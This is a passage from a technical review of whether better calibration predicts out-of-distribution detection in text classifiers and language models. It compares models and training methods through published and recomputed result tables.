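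The other sources were posts from 20 Newsgroups (on subjects such as motorcycles and computer hardware), image captions from Multi30K, sentences from the translation dataset WMT16, and sentence pairs from SNLI and the similar dataset RTE. Most of these texts are not reviews, so neither "positive" nor "negative" is a correct label for them.

Seven of the classifiers used, at most, pre-trained word vectors from GloVe or word2vec. The simplest, the bag-of-words model, uses only which words occur, not their order. Others average the word vectors, process them in sequence with an LSTM, or process short runs of neighbouring words with a convolutional network. The four pre-trained models were two sizes of BERT, the large version of RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The table gives means over the five sources, in percent.

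| Model | Accuracy on SST-2 | Mean AUROC | Mean FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 54.2 | 88.4 |
| Average, word2vec | 81.4 | 51.8 | 86.2 |
| Average, GloVe | 80.3 | 64.5 | 76.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 60.4 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, word2vec | 85.3 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 84.8 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| DistilBERT | – | 83.1 | 42.5 |
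| BERT Base | 91.9 | 88.1 | 33.0 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.4 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 88.7 | 43.0 |

Every pre-trained model beat every older one on both AUROC and FAR95. The word2vec LSTM was no better than guessing by AUROC, at 49.3%, and its FAR95 of 92.2% was close to the 95% expected from guessing. Model size made little difference among the pre-trained models, since BERT Large's AUROC was only 0.3 points higher than BERT Base's.

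### Higher confidence on newsgroup posts than on film reviews

On 20 Newsgroups, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17%, far below chance. Given a random newsgroup post and a random film review, it is more confident about the post roughly 83% of the time. Its FAR95 was 100%, so a confidence threshold high enough to flag 95% of the posts also flags essentially every film review.

Length may be part of the reason. Suppose a classifier adds up a small contribution from each word, and each word of irrelevant text moves the score by 0.3 towards "positive" or "negative" at random. The contributions partly cancel, but the typical total grows with the square root of the number of words. It rises from about 1.2 after 16 words to about 6 after 400, which raises the confidence from 0.77 to 0.998. Newsgroup posts tend to be much longer than SST-2 reviews, so a classifier of this kind would label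 a post about motorcycles with very high confidence.

Length can't explain everything, though, because the model that averages word2vec vectors had an AUROC of only 19% on the same posts, and an average doesn't grow with the length of the text. Perhaps the vocabulary of the newsgroups lies well to one side of the boundary between positive and negative. That would be the case Zhu and colleagues describe, where unfamiliar inputs are far from the training data but also far from the boundary, so the model has little doubt about the label.

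Treating high confidence as a sign of unfamiliar text would raise the bag-of-words model's AUROC on newsgroup posts from 17% to 83%, the same as BERT Base's. But the same reversal would lower its AUROC on Multi30K captions from 77% to 23%. One would have to know what kind of unfamiliar text to expect in order to decide whether to reverse the detector.

### Why RoBERTa ranks first on one measure and fourth on the other

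RoBERTa had the best mean AUROC of the eleven models, but its mean FAR95 of 43.0% was ten percentage points worse than BERT Base's and slightly worse than DistilBERT's. The results for each source show where this discrepancy arises.

| Source | AUROC, BERT Base | AUROC, RoBERTa | FAR95, BERT Base | FAR95, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 83 | 90 | 35 | 22 |
| Multi30K | 93 | 89 | 22 | 61 |
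| RTE | 89 | 90 | 32 | 36 |
| SNLI | 92 | 92 | 28 | 29 |
| WMT16 | 85 | 83 | 48 | 65 |

AUROC averages over all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. FAR95 depends on the unfamiliar inputs that are hardest to detect, because the confidence threshold must rise until 95% of unfamiliar inputs fall below it. A small group of unfamiliar inputs with very high confidence therefore raises FAR95 a lot while lowering AUROC only slightly.

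One detector can have a better AUROC than another but a worse FAR95. In an extreme example, the first detector gives 90% of the unfamiliar inputs lower confidence than any familiar input, and the other 10% higher confidence than any familiar input. Its AUROC is 90%, but its FAR95 is 100%, because catching 95% of the unfamiliar inputs requires flagging some of the high-confidence group, and therefore every familiar input too. The second detector gives all the unfamiliar inputs a confidence of 0.8, with a fifth of the familiar inputs below that and the rest above. Its AUROC is only 80%, but its FAR95 is 20%.

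RoBERTa's results on Multi30K look like a mild version of this. Its AUROC is 4 points lower than BERT Base's, but its FAR95 is almost three times as high, so RoBERTa was probably very confident about a minority of the captions. The better detector therefore depends on the use, and BERT Base is the better choice for catching nearly all unfamiliar text, at least for captions and translated news. This also complicates any claim that calibration predicts detection, since the same confidence scores can support the claim on one measure and contradict it on the other.

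### What the two 2020 studies show together

Desai and Durrett found that pre-trained models were mostly better calibrated than ESIM on unfamiliar domains, and in the sentiment study, pre-trained models detected unfamiliar text better than older models did. These findings are consistent with the idea that better calibrated models are better detectors, but they don't establish it.

BERT Base is the only model that appears in both studies, because Desai and Durrett used the smaller version of RoBERTa, and ESIM and Decomposable Attention were not among the sentiment classifiers. The studies also differ in their tasks and in the kind of shift they tested. The calibration tests used new domains where the old labels still applied, while the detection tests used text with no correct label, on which a sentiment classifier can't be calibrated in the usual sense.

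Even with identical models and data, the comparison would be little more than one contrast between two groups, pre-trained and older models. The pre-trained models were also newer, mostly larger and more accurate, so any of these properties would appear to predict detection equally well.

Across the ten models with a listed accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy on SST-2 and mean AUROC is 0.59, but among the seven older models alone it is −0.21. (Both figures are new calculations from the published results.) The positive correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between the pre-trained and older models. Within the older group, the most accurate model, the word2vec LSTM, was the worst detector. A correlation between calibration and detection across both groups could also disappear within a single group.

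Pre-training could be a common cause of better calibration and better detection, improving each in a different way. It might improve calibration by raising accuracy on new domains, so that confidence doesn't have to drop as much to match accuracy. It might improve detection by giving the model internal representations in which different kinds of text lie far apart.

There is good evidence for the second route. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) used SST film reviews and four of the same five unfamiliar sources, but discarded the sentiment labels. Without labels there is no classifier, so there is no confidence to calibrate. They measured how far a text's representations lay from those of the film reviews at each of RoBERTa's twelve layers and reached an AUROC of 99.8%. The same method with BERT reached 93.3%. So RoBERTa's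 representations separate film reviews from these sources almost perfectly before it is trained to judge sentiment.

Xu and colleagues also tried a detector based only on word frequencies, which reached 78.0%. The bag-of-words classifier averaged about 53% on the same four sources. The words therefore contained information useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but training the classifier to separate positive from negative reviews had produced a confidence score that made poor use of it.

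There may still be a direct link between calibration and detection, but the results of the two 2020 studies would be much the same without one.

### Accuracy as an explanation

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* calls higher accuracy a flawed explanation for the robustness of pre-trained models. The researchers had not expected these models to be better at detecting unfamiliar text, because earlier work on images had found that higher accuracy doesn't reliably improve detection.

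Their own results give another reason for doubt. Replacing word2vec vectors with GloVe vectors lowered the accuracy of all three types of network on SST-2 by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but raised their detection AUROC by 3 to 13 points.

The researchers instead offer several partial explanations, including the diversity and quantity of pre-training text. They point out that quantity alone can't be enough, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on only about 3 billion. They also suggest that the training method may help, since image models trained on unlabelled data had been much better at detection. They don't test these explanations against each other.

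Newer evidence on accuracy comes from image classifiers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 versions of ResNet-50 with 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The versions all learned from the same ImageNet pictures but with different training recipes. This removes differences in architecture and data, which the comparison of BERT with older text models could not do.

Across all 56 models, detection had almost no correlation with accuracy (rank correlation 0.04). Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76.2% (0.38), then declined very slightly (−0.08). The less accurate classifiers were mostly trained on images altered to fool them, so much of the initial improvement may reflect that kind of training. Recipes that raise accuracy by blending training images tended to narrow the range of the classifiers' highest raw scores, which made the scores for familiar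 and unfamiliar images overlap more.

The same study reports ECE for its classifiers, and lower ECE did not always come with better detection. A classifier trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, had an ECE of 20.4 points and a mean AUROC of 84.1%. One trained with AugMix, which combines several distorted copies of an image, had an ECE of 1.9 and an AUROC of 89.7%. These two results fit the idea that calibration predicts detection. But when classifiers were trained on mildly altered images, strengthening the alterations lowered ECE from 3.5 to 1.6 and also lowered AUROC from 88.9% to 87.5%. For these image classifiers, very poor calibration may be a warning sign of poor detection, but small differences in ECE seem to be of little use in predicting it.

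### Calibration and detection on the same text models

A fairer test for text would measure calibration and out-of-distribution detection on the same models and data. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) did this in three languages.

- **English.** The models assign voice commands to one of 150 intents, such as transferring money. The unfamiliar inputs are commands that match none of the intents.
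- **Danish.** The models find names in news text. The unfamiliar inputs are tweets.
- **Finnish.** The models label words by part of speech. The unfamiliar inputs come from hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry.

The study covered five models based on LSTMs, which learned from the task data alone, and three based on pre-trained BERT. Most include a technique for estimating uncertainty. The ensemble combines ten LSTMs. The Bayesian LSTM learns a range of plausible values for each weight, and the variational models repeat each prediction with different parts of the network switched off. The ST-τ LSTM treats its computation as moves between a small number of states. SNGP and DDU are meant to make BERT's uncertainty reflect how far an input lies from the training data. Three of the eight models are missing from the English results because their training failed.

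The table gives the adaptive calibration error (ACE), a variant of ECE that uses bins with equal numbers of predictions and covers the probability of every label, not only the top one. An ACE of zero is perfect. Each model's AUROC is for the uncertainty score that worked best for that model, which is not always confidence, so the AUROCs are somewhat optimistic.

| Language | Model | Accuracy, familiar (%) | ACE, familiar | ACE, unfamiliar | AUROC (%) |
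|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | LSTM | 79 | 0.49 | – | 88 |
| | Bayesian LSTM | 59 | 0.22 | – | 86 |
| | LSTM ensemble | 81 | 0.09 | – | 92 |
| | Variational BERT | 45 | 0.22 | – | 80 |
| | DDU BERT | 79 | 0.00 | – | 88 |
| Danish | LSTM | 93 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 50 |
| | Variational LSTM | 90 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 60 |
| | ST-τ LSTM | 92 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 54 |
| | Bayesian LSTM | 93 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 65 |
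| | LSTM ensemble | 95 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 60 |
| | SNGP BERT | 22 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 86 |
| | Variational BERT | 94 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 86 |
| | DDU BERT | 92 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 86 |
| Finnish | LSTM | 75 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 63 |
| | Variational LSTM | 27 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 51 |
| | ST-τ LSTM | 76 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 62 |
| | Bayesian LSTM | 27 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 51 |
| | LSTM ensemble | 81 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 67 |
| | Variational BERT | 87 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 64 |
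| | SNGP BERT | 18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 54 |
| | DDU BERT | 87 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 61 |

Pre-trained models have a clear advantage only in Danish, where every BERT model reached 86% and no LSTM did better than 65%, but the Danish test set contains just 109 tweets. In English and Finnish, the LSTM ensemble was the best detector. A plain LSTM reached 88% in English, more than the 84.4% that Xu and colleagues' best RoBERTa detector achieved without training labels on the same collection of commands. Training labels can evidently make up for some of the lack of pre-training.

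In English, the LSTM and DDU BERT were equally accurate, and their uncertainty was equally good at ranking unfamiliar commands above familiar ones. But the LSTM had the highest calibration error of the five models, and DDU BERT had the lowest. The LSTM was so underconfident that it needed 144 labels on average to cover 95% of its probability, while DDU BERT needed about 1.5.

Ulmer and colleagues do not report a correlation between calibration error and AUROC, so the rank correlations below are new calculations from the rounded figures in the table. A negative value means better-calibrated models tended to be better detectors.

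| Calibration measure and models | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE on familiar data, all models | −0.37 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| ACE on familiar data, only models with accuracy above 50% | −0.32 | 0.22 | −0.60 |
| ACE on unfamiliar data, all models | – | 0.44 | 0.18 |

These correlations are weak, and their signs change in both Danish and Finnish when the models that failed to learn their task are left out. With eight models, a rank correlation must have an absolute value of at least about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with five models it must be perfect. The data are compatible with no relation, and also with a moderate one in either direction.

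The Finnish Bayesian LSTM shows how a failed model can distort the result. It had the lowest calibration error of the Finnish models, but its accuracy was only 27%, it spread its probability over all 16 labels, and it detected unfamiliar text no better than chance. Like the WNLI model in the GLUE study, it was well calibrated because its predictions were uninformative.

Calibration on the unfamiliar data doesn't predict detection any better. In Danish, two of the three best detectors, Variational BERT and DDU BERT, had the highest calibration errors on tweets.

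The paper also reports ECE, which gives correlations of −0.41, −0.21 and −0.53. All three are negative, as one would expect if calibration helped, but the ECE values are odd. In English they lie between 77.0 and 78.0 for every model, even though accuracy ranges from 45% to 81%. An error that large is implausible for DDU BERT, which was usually confident and usually right, so these values probably don't measure the same thing as ECE elsewhere.

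### More training data and worse uncertainty

Ulmer and colleagues also trained each model on smaller samples of the data, and concluded that more training data can make a pre-trained model's uncertainty worse on unfamiliar text. This finding mainly concerns something closer to failure detection than to out-of-distribution detection, because they tested whether a model was more uncertain where its *loss* was higher, that is, where it gave the correct label a lower probability. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if uncertainty and loss put all cases in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

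For individual words in Danish news, DDU BERT's τ was 0.56. On tweets it fell to 0.25. The plain LSTM's τ barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.47. DDU BERT could therefore tell tweets from news much better than the LSTM could, with an AUROC of 86% against 50%, but its uncertainty was a poorer guide to which words in the tweets it would get wrong. (For whole sentences, τ was often negative, so higher uncertainty went with lower loss.)

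On the tweets, the models with the least training data had the highest values of τ. Every model of a given type trained for the same number of steps regardless of sample size, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gradually makes a model forget features that would have raised its uncertainty. A later paper by He and colleagues proposed much the same explanation for poor calibration under distribution shift, and its experiments support it more directly.

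Detection followed a different pattern. With more training data, the AUROC of DDU BERT and Variational BERT rose in Danish, while in English, Variational BERT became a worse detector and a less accurate classifier. For the Danish models, the extra data made unfamiliar tweets easier to detect but made the models' uncertainty a less reliable guide to where they had made errors in those tweets.

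## Fine-tuning BERT to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs

Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with two extra penalties, and both its calibration and its detection score improved in all six of their tests. Their experiment shows how deliberately improving a model's calibration affects detection, which Ulmer and colleagues couldn't show by comparing finished models. It is the strongest case that the two can improve together, although part of the agreement comes from how Kong and colleagues score detection.

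### BERT against a small convolutional network

Kong and colleagues first trained a pre-trained BERT model and a small convolutional network on 15 of the 20 subjects in the newsgroup collection. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5% compared with 4.0% for the convolutional network. BERT was also highly confident about many posts from the five subjects left out of training.

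Desai and Durrett, by contrast, found that BERT's ECE was below 3% on every familiar dataset. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Kong and colleagues trained on only 7,010 labelled posts, going through them up to ten times, while Desai and Durrett had much larger training sets. Kong and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to a very large model overfitting a small set of labels.

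They compared the two networks' confidence on the missing subjects using histograms, not a detection score. BERT could be more confident than the convolutional network about unfamiliar posts and still be better at giving them lower confidence than familiar ones.

### The two penalties

Both penalties use artificial examples. Kong and colleagues make these by altering *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent a text at BERT's input. They alter the numbers because words can't be changed by small amounts. They think of real texts as lying on a surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible embeddings.

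The near-data penalty uses examples that should lie close to this surface:

1. Take a training text $x$ and pick another training text at random.
2. Shift the embedding of $x$ by at most 0.0001 per coordinate, in the direction that makes BERT's internal representation of it more like that of the other text.
3. Give the shifted text $x'$ a mixed label $y'$, with 90% of the probability on the label of $x$ and 10% on the other text's label.
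4. Penalise BERT for any difference between its prediction and the mixed label.

If a post about motorcycles moves towards one about hockey, the target becomes 90% motorcycles and 10% hockey. Like label smoothing, this discourages BERT from giving any label a probability of 100%, but it moves probability to at most one other label.

The off-data penalty uses examples that should lie off the surface:

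1. Shift the embedding of $x$ by 0.001 per coordinate, ten times as far, in the direction that most increases BERT's classification loss. Earlier work suggests that this direction leads away from real data.
2. Penalise BERT for being confident about the result, $x''$. The penalty is the negative entropy of the prediction, which is lowest when all $K$ labels have probability $1/K$.

Training minimises the ordinary loss $\ell$ plus both penalties:

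$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(x, y)] + \lambda_{\text{on}}\,\mathbb{E}\,[D_{\text{KL}}(y', p(x'))] + \lambda_{\text{off}}\,\mathbb{E}\,[-H(p(x''))]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes BERT's parameters, $p$ its predicted probabilities, $D_{\text{KL}}$ a measure of the difference between two distributions, and $H$ entropy. Kong and colleagues set both weights $\lambda$ to 1. BERT never trains on real unfamiliar text.

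### Results on six pairs of datasets

The familiar data came from 20 Newsgroups, from Web of Science (scientific articles in 134 categories) and from questions on Yahoo Answers. For each collection, the unfamiliar data were either categories left out of training or a different dataset. The detection score in the table is NBAUCC (explained below), where higher is better. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

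| Training data | Unfamiliar data | ECE, plain BERT | ECE, with penalties | Detection, plain BERT | Detection, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newsgroups | Other 5 newsgroups | 9.24 | 3.69 | 2.66 | 9.69 |
| 20 newsgroups | SST-2 film reviews | 11.61 | 4.43 | 21.65 | 63.92 |
| 100 science categories | Other 34 categories | 6.81 | 3.24 | 23.12 | 35.60 |
| 134 science categories | AG News | 6.74 | 3.04 | 49.84 | 71.13 |
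| 8 Yahoo categories | Other 2 categories | 10.11 | 3.03 | 8.35 | 14.94 |
| 10 Yahoo categories | Yelp reviews | 10.54 | 3.42 | 13.88 | 29.40 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points in every case. Kong and colleagues also compared their method with plain BERT and seven other ways of training or adjusting it, including temperature scaling, label smoothing and a penalty on confident output for ordinary training texts. Their method had the best detection score on all six pairs and the lowest ECE on five. The exception was the full Yahoo data, where the penalty on confident output had a slightly lower ECE (2.96).

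The comparison may favor the new method on detection, because Kong and colleagues chose the other methods' settings for the lowest ECE on familiar data. A stronger penalty on confident output, for example, might have improved detection of unfamiliar text but worsened calibration.

### A detection score that depends on calibration

NBAUCC stands for "normalized bounded area under the calibration curve". For a threshold $\tau$, the detector flags every input with confidence below $\tau$. The score $F_1(\tau)$ combines the share of flagged inputs that really are unfamiliar with the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. NBAUCC averages $F_1$ over 50 thresholds, which run up to 0.5 in the main results:

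$$\text{NBAUCC}_{0.5} = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} F_1(0.01\,i)$$

Kong and colleagues illustrate their objection to AUROC with two models. Both give two familiar inputs confidences of 0.90 and 0.95. The overconfident model gives two unfamiliar inputs 0.80 and 0.85, while the model they call well calibrated gives them 0.10 and 0.15. Both models have an AUROC of 100%, but the overconfident model has an NBAUCC of 0 and the other has 77%. Separating the inputs requires a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 for the overconfident model, but any threshold between 0.15 and 0.90 works for the other. (The appendix text swaps the models' names, but its table is correct.)

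A wide range of workable thresholds helps someone who has to guess the value. But familiar data alone is enough to set a threshold, for instance just below the confidence of nearly all familiar inputs. In this example, that gives a threshold slightly under 0.90, which works for both models.

The main version of NBAUCC also doesn't work for classifiers with two labels, like the sentiment classifiers in the previous section. Their confidence is never below 0.5, so they score zero however well they separate familiar from unfamiliar text.

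The main problem with using NBAUCC to test whether calibration predicts detection is that it depends on the size of the confidence scores as well as their order. Plain BERT is overconfident on familiar data, so lowering all its confidence scores reduces its ECE. The same change pushes more unfamiliar inputs below 0.5, which can raise NBAUCC even if the ranking stays the same. Temperature scaling, which mostly lowers confidence here, reduced ECE and raised NBAUCC on all six pairs.

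This may explain much of the strong association in the published results. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between low ECE and high NBAUCC, calculated for this report from the paper's tables, is 0.87 for 20 newsgroups against SST-2 but only 0.48 for 15 newsgroups against the other five. But unseen categories don't always weaken the association. For Web of Science, the correlation is 0.98 with unseen categories and 0.57 with AG News, and for Yahoo it is 0.97 with unseen categories and 0.82 with Yelp.

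All six correlations are positive, and most are much stronger than those calculated from Ulmer and colleagues' results, which used AUROC. They remain positive without the new method, ranging from 0.26 to 0.98.

Two methods partly explain why the correlation is weakest on the 15 newsgroups. The penalty on confident output had the third-worst ECE of the nine methods (7.16) but the second-best detection score (8.78). Manifold mixup, which trains on blends of BERT's internal representations, had the fourth-best ECE (5.04) but the worst detection score (2.36).

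### One penalty at a time

Kong and colleagues also trained BERT with each penalty alone and tried four step sizes for the near-data penalty. These results separate calibration from detection more clearly.

| Version of BERT | ECE, 20 newsgroups | Detection of SST-2 | ECE, 15 newsgroups | Detection of other 5 newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.61 | 21.65 | 9.24 | 2.66 |
| Off-data penalty only | 7.98 | 55.40 | 6.51 | 6.22 |
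| Near-data only, step 0.01 | 5.00 | 35.80 | 2.77 | 7.94 |
| Near-data only, step 0.001 | 4.43 | 38.00 | 3.52 | 7.39 |
| Near-data only, step 0.0001 | 6.76 | 43.87 | 4.48 | 5.33 |
| Near-data only, step 0.00001 | 6.35 | 35.70 | 4.69 | 3.83 |
| Both penalties | 4.43 | 63.92 | 3.69 | 9.69 |

With SST-2 as the unfamiliar data, the off-data penalty alone gave an ECE of 7.98 and a detection score of 55.40. The near-data penalty with the largest step gave better calibration, with an ECE of 5.00, but a lower detection score of 35.80. The off-data penalty still scores higher on detection when the thresholds in NBAUCC run up to 1 instead of 0.5.

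Models with the same ECE can have very different detection scores. Using both penalties gave an ECE of 4.43 and a detection score of 63.92. Using only the near-data penalty, with a step of 0.001, gave the same ECE but a detection score of 38.00.

On the unseen newsgroups, by contrast, the near-data penalty with the largest step beat the off-data penalty on both ECE and detection, and among the four near-data versions, those with lower ECE were always better at detection. Kong and colleagues suggest that the near-data penalty also helps to detect unfamiliar text from a source similar to the training data. Choosing between the two penalties by ECE would have given the better detector of unseen newsgroups but the worse detector of film reviews.

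The size of the off-data step also involves a trade-off. When the step was too small, the artificial examples were too close to real texts, so BERT became underconfident on familiar data and ECE rose sharply. When it was too large, the penalty had little effect and detection got worse.

### The same method measured by AUROC

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, Hu and Khan (2021) tested Kong and colleagues' method with AUROC, which doesn't rise just because a model is less confident overall. They trained separate versions of BERT on newsgroup posts, TREC questions and SST film reviews, and tested each version on five unfamiliar datasets. The table gives mean AUROCs in percent.

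| Training data | Plain BERT | Kong and colleagues' penalties | Real outliers | Hu and Khan's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 91.75 | 95.74 | 98.62 | 99.69 |
| TREC | 63.46 | 76.79 | 95.34 | 99.44 |
| SST | 75.59 | 81.80 | 86.65 | 91.92 |

The penalties raised the mean AUROC by 4 to 13 points, so they helped BERT separate unfamiliar text from familiar text rather than merely lowering its confidence. Training BERT to give near-uniform output on real outliers (Wikipedia sentences) worked even better on average. Hu and Khan's own method, which uses both real and artificial outliers, did best.

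Hu and Khan measured detection but not ECE, so their results confirm only the detection half of the claim that detection and calibration improve together. Detection also did not improve on every dataset. For BERT trained on SST, AUROC rose from 70.8% to 93.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 71.9% to 86.0% on Yelp restaurant reviews, but fell from 79.2% to 74.2% on sentences from WMT16.

Better calibration and better out-of-distribution detection can conflict on IMDB. Its texts are also film reviews, so BERT may label most of them correctly. Low confidence would then help a detector but make calibration worse.

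### Later methods for BERT

Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Triple-Hybrid Energy-based Model Makes Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, tried to improve both properties without an explicit penalty on confidence. An energy-based model uses a classifier's raw scores for two purposes: to choose a label, and to estimate how probable the text itself is. If $f_y(x)$ is the raw score of label $y$ for text $x$, then

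$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a sum over all possible texts and labels. Xu and Zhang train the model to maximise $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z$ exactly, so they approximate the sums over texts with up to 65,536 stored examples. These all come from the training data, so this model doesn't see unfamiliar text during training either.

On Kong and colleagues' six pairs, Xu and Zhang's method had a mean ECE of 2.65, compared with 3.47 for Kong and colleagues' method and 9.17 for plain BERT. The mean detection scores were 36.88, 37.44 and 19.91, respectively. In their abstract, Xu and Zhang report a large improvement over earlier methods on both calibration and detection, but compared with Kong and colleagues' method, only calibration improved. With Yelp as the unfamiliar data, Xu and Zhang's method had the lower ECE (2.19 against 3.42)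 but a much lower detection score (19.73 against 29.40).

Xu and Zhang also tested a version that learns only $p(x \mid y)$. On the full Web of Science data, its ECE was 13.73, about twice plain BERT's 6.74, but its detection score was higher, at 57.94 compared with 49.84. So a model can be much worse calibrated and still detect unfamiliar text better, even on a metric that favours calibrated models.

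*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) reports good calibration and out-of-distribution detection for SNGP, one of the methods that Ulmer and colleagues tested. SNGP constrains BERT so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in the model's internal representation, then uses a final layer whose uncertainty grows with that distance. On chatbot requests, SNGP was about as well calibrated as an ensemble of separately trained models and was the best at detecting requests outside the chatbot's services.

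But the researchers measured calibration on familiar and unfamiliar requests together, so high confidence on unfamiliar requests directly raised ECE. In this test, the calibration measure (ECE) and the detection measure (NBAUCC) each partly capture what the other is meant to measure.

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes SNGP as matching ensembles on calibration and out-of-distribution detection while using about as much computation as a single model. But SNGP training can fail, as it did in Ulmer and colleagues' study.

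### Large language models

Recent work on fine-tuning large language models often reports better calibration alongside results other than out-of-distribution detection. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cut ECE by up to 84% while keeping accuracy competitive on unfamiliar data, but that accuracy doesn't show that the model can recognise the data as unfamiliar. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence more accurately. Both calibration and failure detection improved, including on medical and legal questions outside the training data. Capital One's *Enhancing trust in large language models via uncertainty-calibrated fine-tuning* does report better identification of out-of-domain prompts.

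*Evidential deep learning* allows a more direct test because the model produces separate numbers for confidence and unfamiliarity. The model assigns each of $K$ answers an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$. With $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ and $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the probability of answer $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, and the *vacuity*, or lack of evidence, is $K/S$.

Hu and Khan illustrate the difference with a classifier of restaurant reviews. A review that calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable might get $\alpha = (50, 50)$, while the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry" should get $(1, 1)$. Both give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, so confidence can't distinguish the ambiguous review from the irrelevant sentence. Vacuity can, because it is 0.02 for the review and 1 for the sentence.

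*Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to large language models. Its method, IB-EDL, discourages very large amounts of evidence, which make a model overconfident. The paper reported low ECE and strong detection of unfamiliar questions.

The calibration result held up in a later test, but most of the detection result did not. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) found that the released code counted four answer options for the familiar questions but five for the unfamiliar ones. Questions in two of the unfamiliar datasets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, almost always have only four. The extra option made the model look more uncertain about unfamiliar questions. When McNamara corrected the count, IB-EDL's AUROC on ARC-Easy fell from 96.1% to 59.6% with no change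 to the trained model. The same setting appears in the code for at least two other methods.

McNamara's corrected results let us compare IB-EDL with standard evidential learning (EDL). The familiar data were elementary science questions from OpenBookQA. The last four columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs by vacuity, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and code | Method | ECE | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | Mathematics |
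|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, released code | EDL | 4.3 | 54.6 | 60.1 | 65.0 | 91.8 |
| | IB-EDL | 3.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama3-8B, McNamara's code | EDL | 4.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 59.3 | 89.8 |
| | IB-EDL | 2.8 | 54.5 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, McNamara's code | EDL | 5.0 | 37.6 | 46.4 | 65.7 | 88.1 |
| | IB-EDL | 2.7 | 40.6 | 48.3 | 66.6 | 71.7 |

IB-EDL was better calibrated each time. It was also the better detector in eight of the nine comparisons on ARC and CommonsenseQA questions, but neither method reached 70% in any of them. These questions resemble the training data, and a model may answer them just as well, so its uncertainty doesn't have to rise.

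On mathematics, the one clearly different subject, standard EDL was worse calibrated but detected the unfamiliar questions 5 to 18 points better. Neither method was consistently better on mathematics when ordinary confidence was the detection score. McNamara trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

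## What temperature scaling and label smoothing do to detection

Kong and colleagues' penalties improved BERT's calibration, but they also changed what BERT learned, so it's hard to tell whether the better calibration improved detection. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it changes only the model's confidence. Label smoothing requires training a new model, but researchers can at least keep the data and architecture the same.

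### Two labels

With two labels, temperature scaling can't affect a detector that uses confidence. If the winning label's raw score exceeds the other one by a gap $g$, confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

A larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence. AUROC and FAR95 therefore stay the same, however much ECE changes.

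Sentiment classifiers behave as the formula predicts. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, used temperature scaling on models trained on SST-2 film reviews. BERT's ECE fell from 6.09 to 3.10 and RoBERTa's from 4.29 to 3.21. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, tested detection with another RoBERTa trained on these reviews. Its AUROC was 71.69% before scaling and 71.64% after. (The formula predicts no change at all. Rounding may explain the difference, because computers store confidences extremely close to 1 as equal.)

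*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* reports a more extreme example, using networks trained to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The paper created unfamiliar records by multiplying one input variable by 10, 100 or 1,000. For one network, confidence had AUROCs of 47.9%, 30.6% and 13.2%, with or without temperature scaling. The network became more confident as the multiplier grew, and no temperature can reverse that order. Adding a measure of unusually large activations inside the network raised the AUROC for the largest multiplier from 13.2% to 93.6%.

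### Three or more labels

With more labels, confidence depends on the gap between the top score and each of the others:

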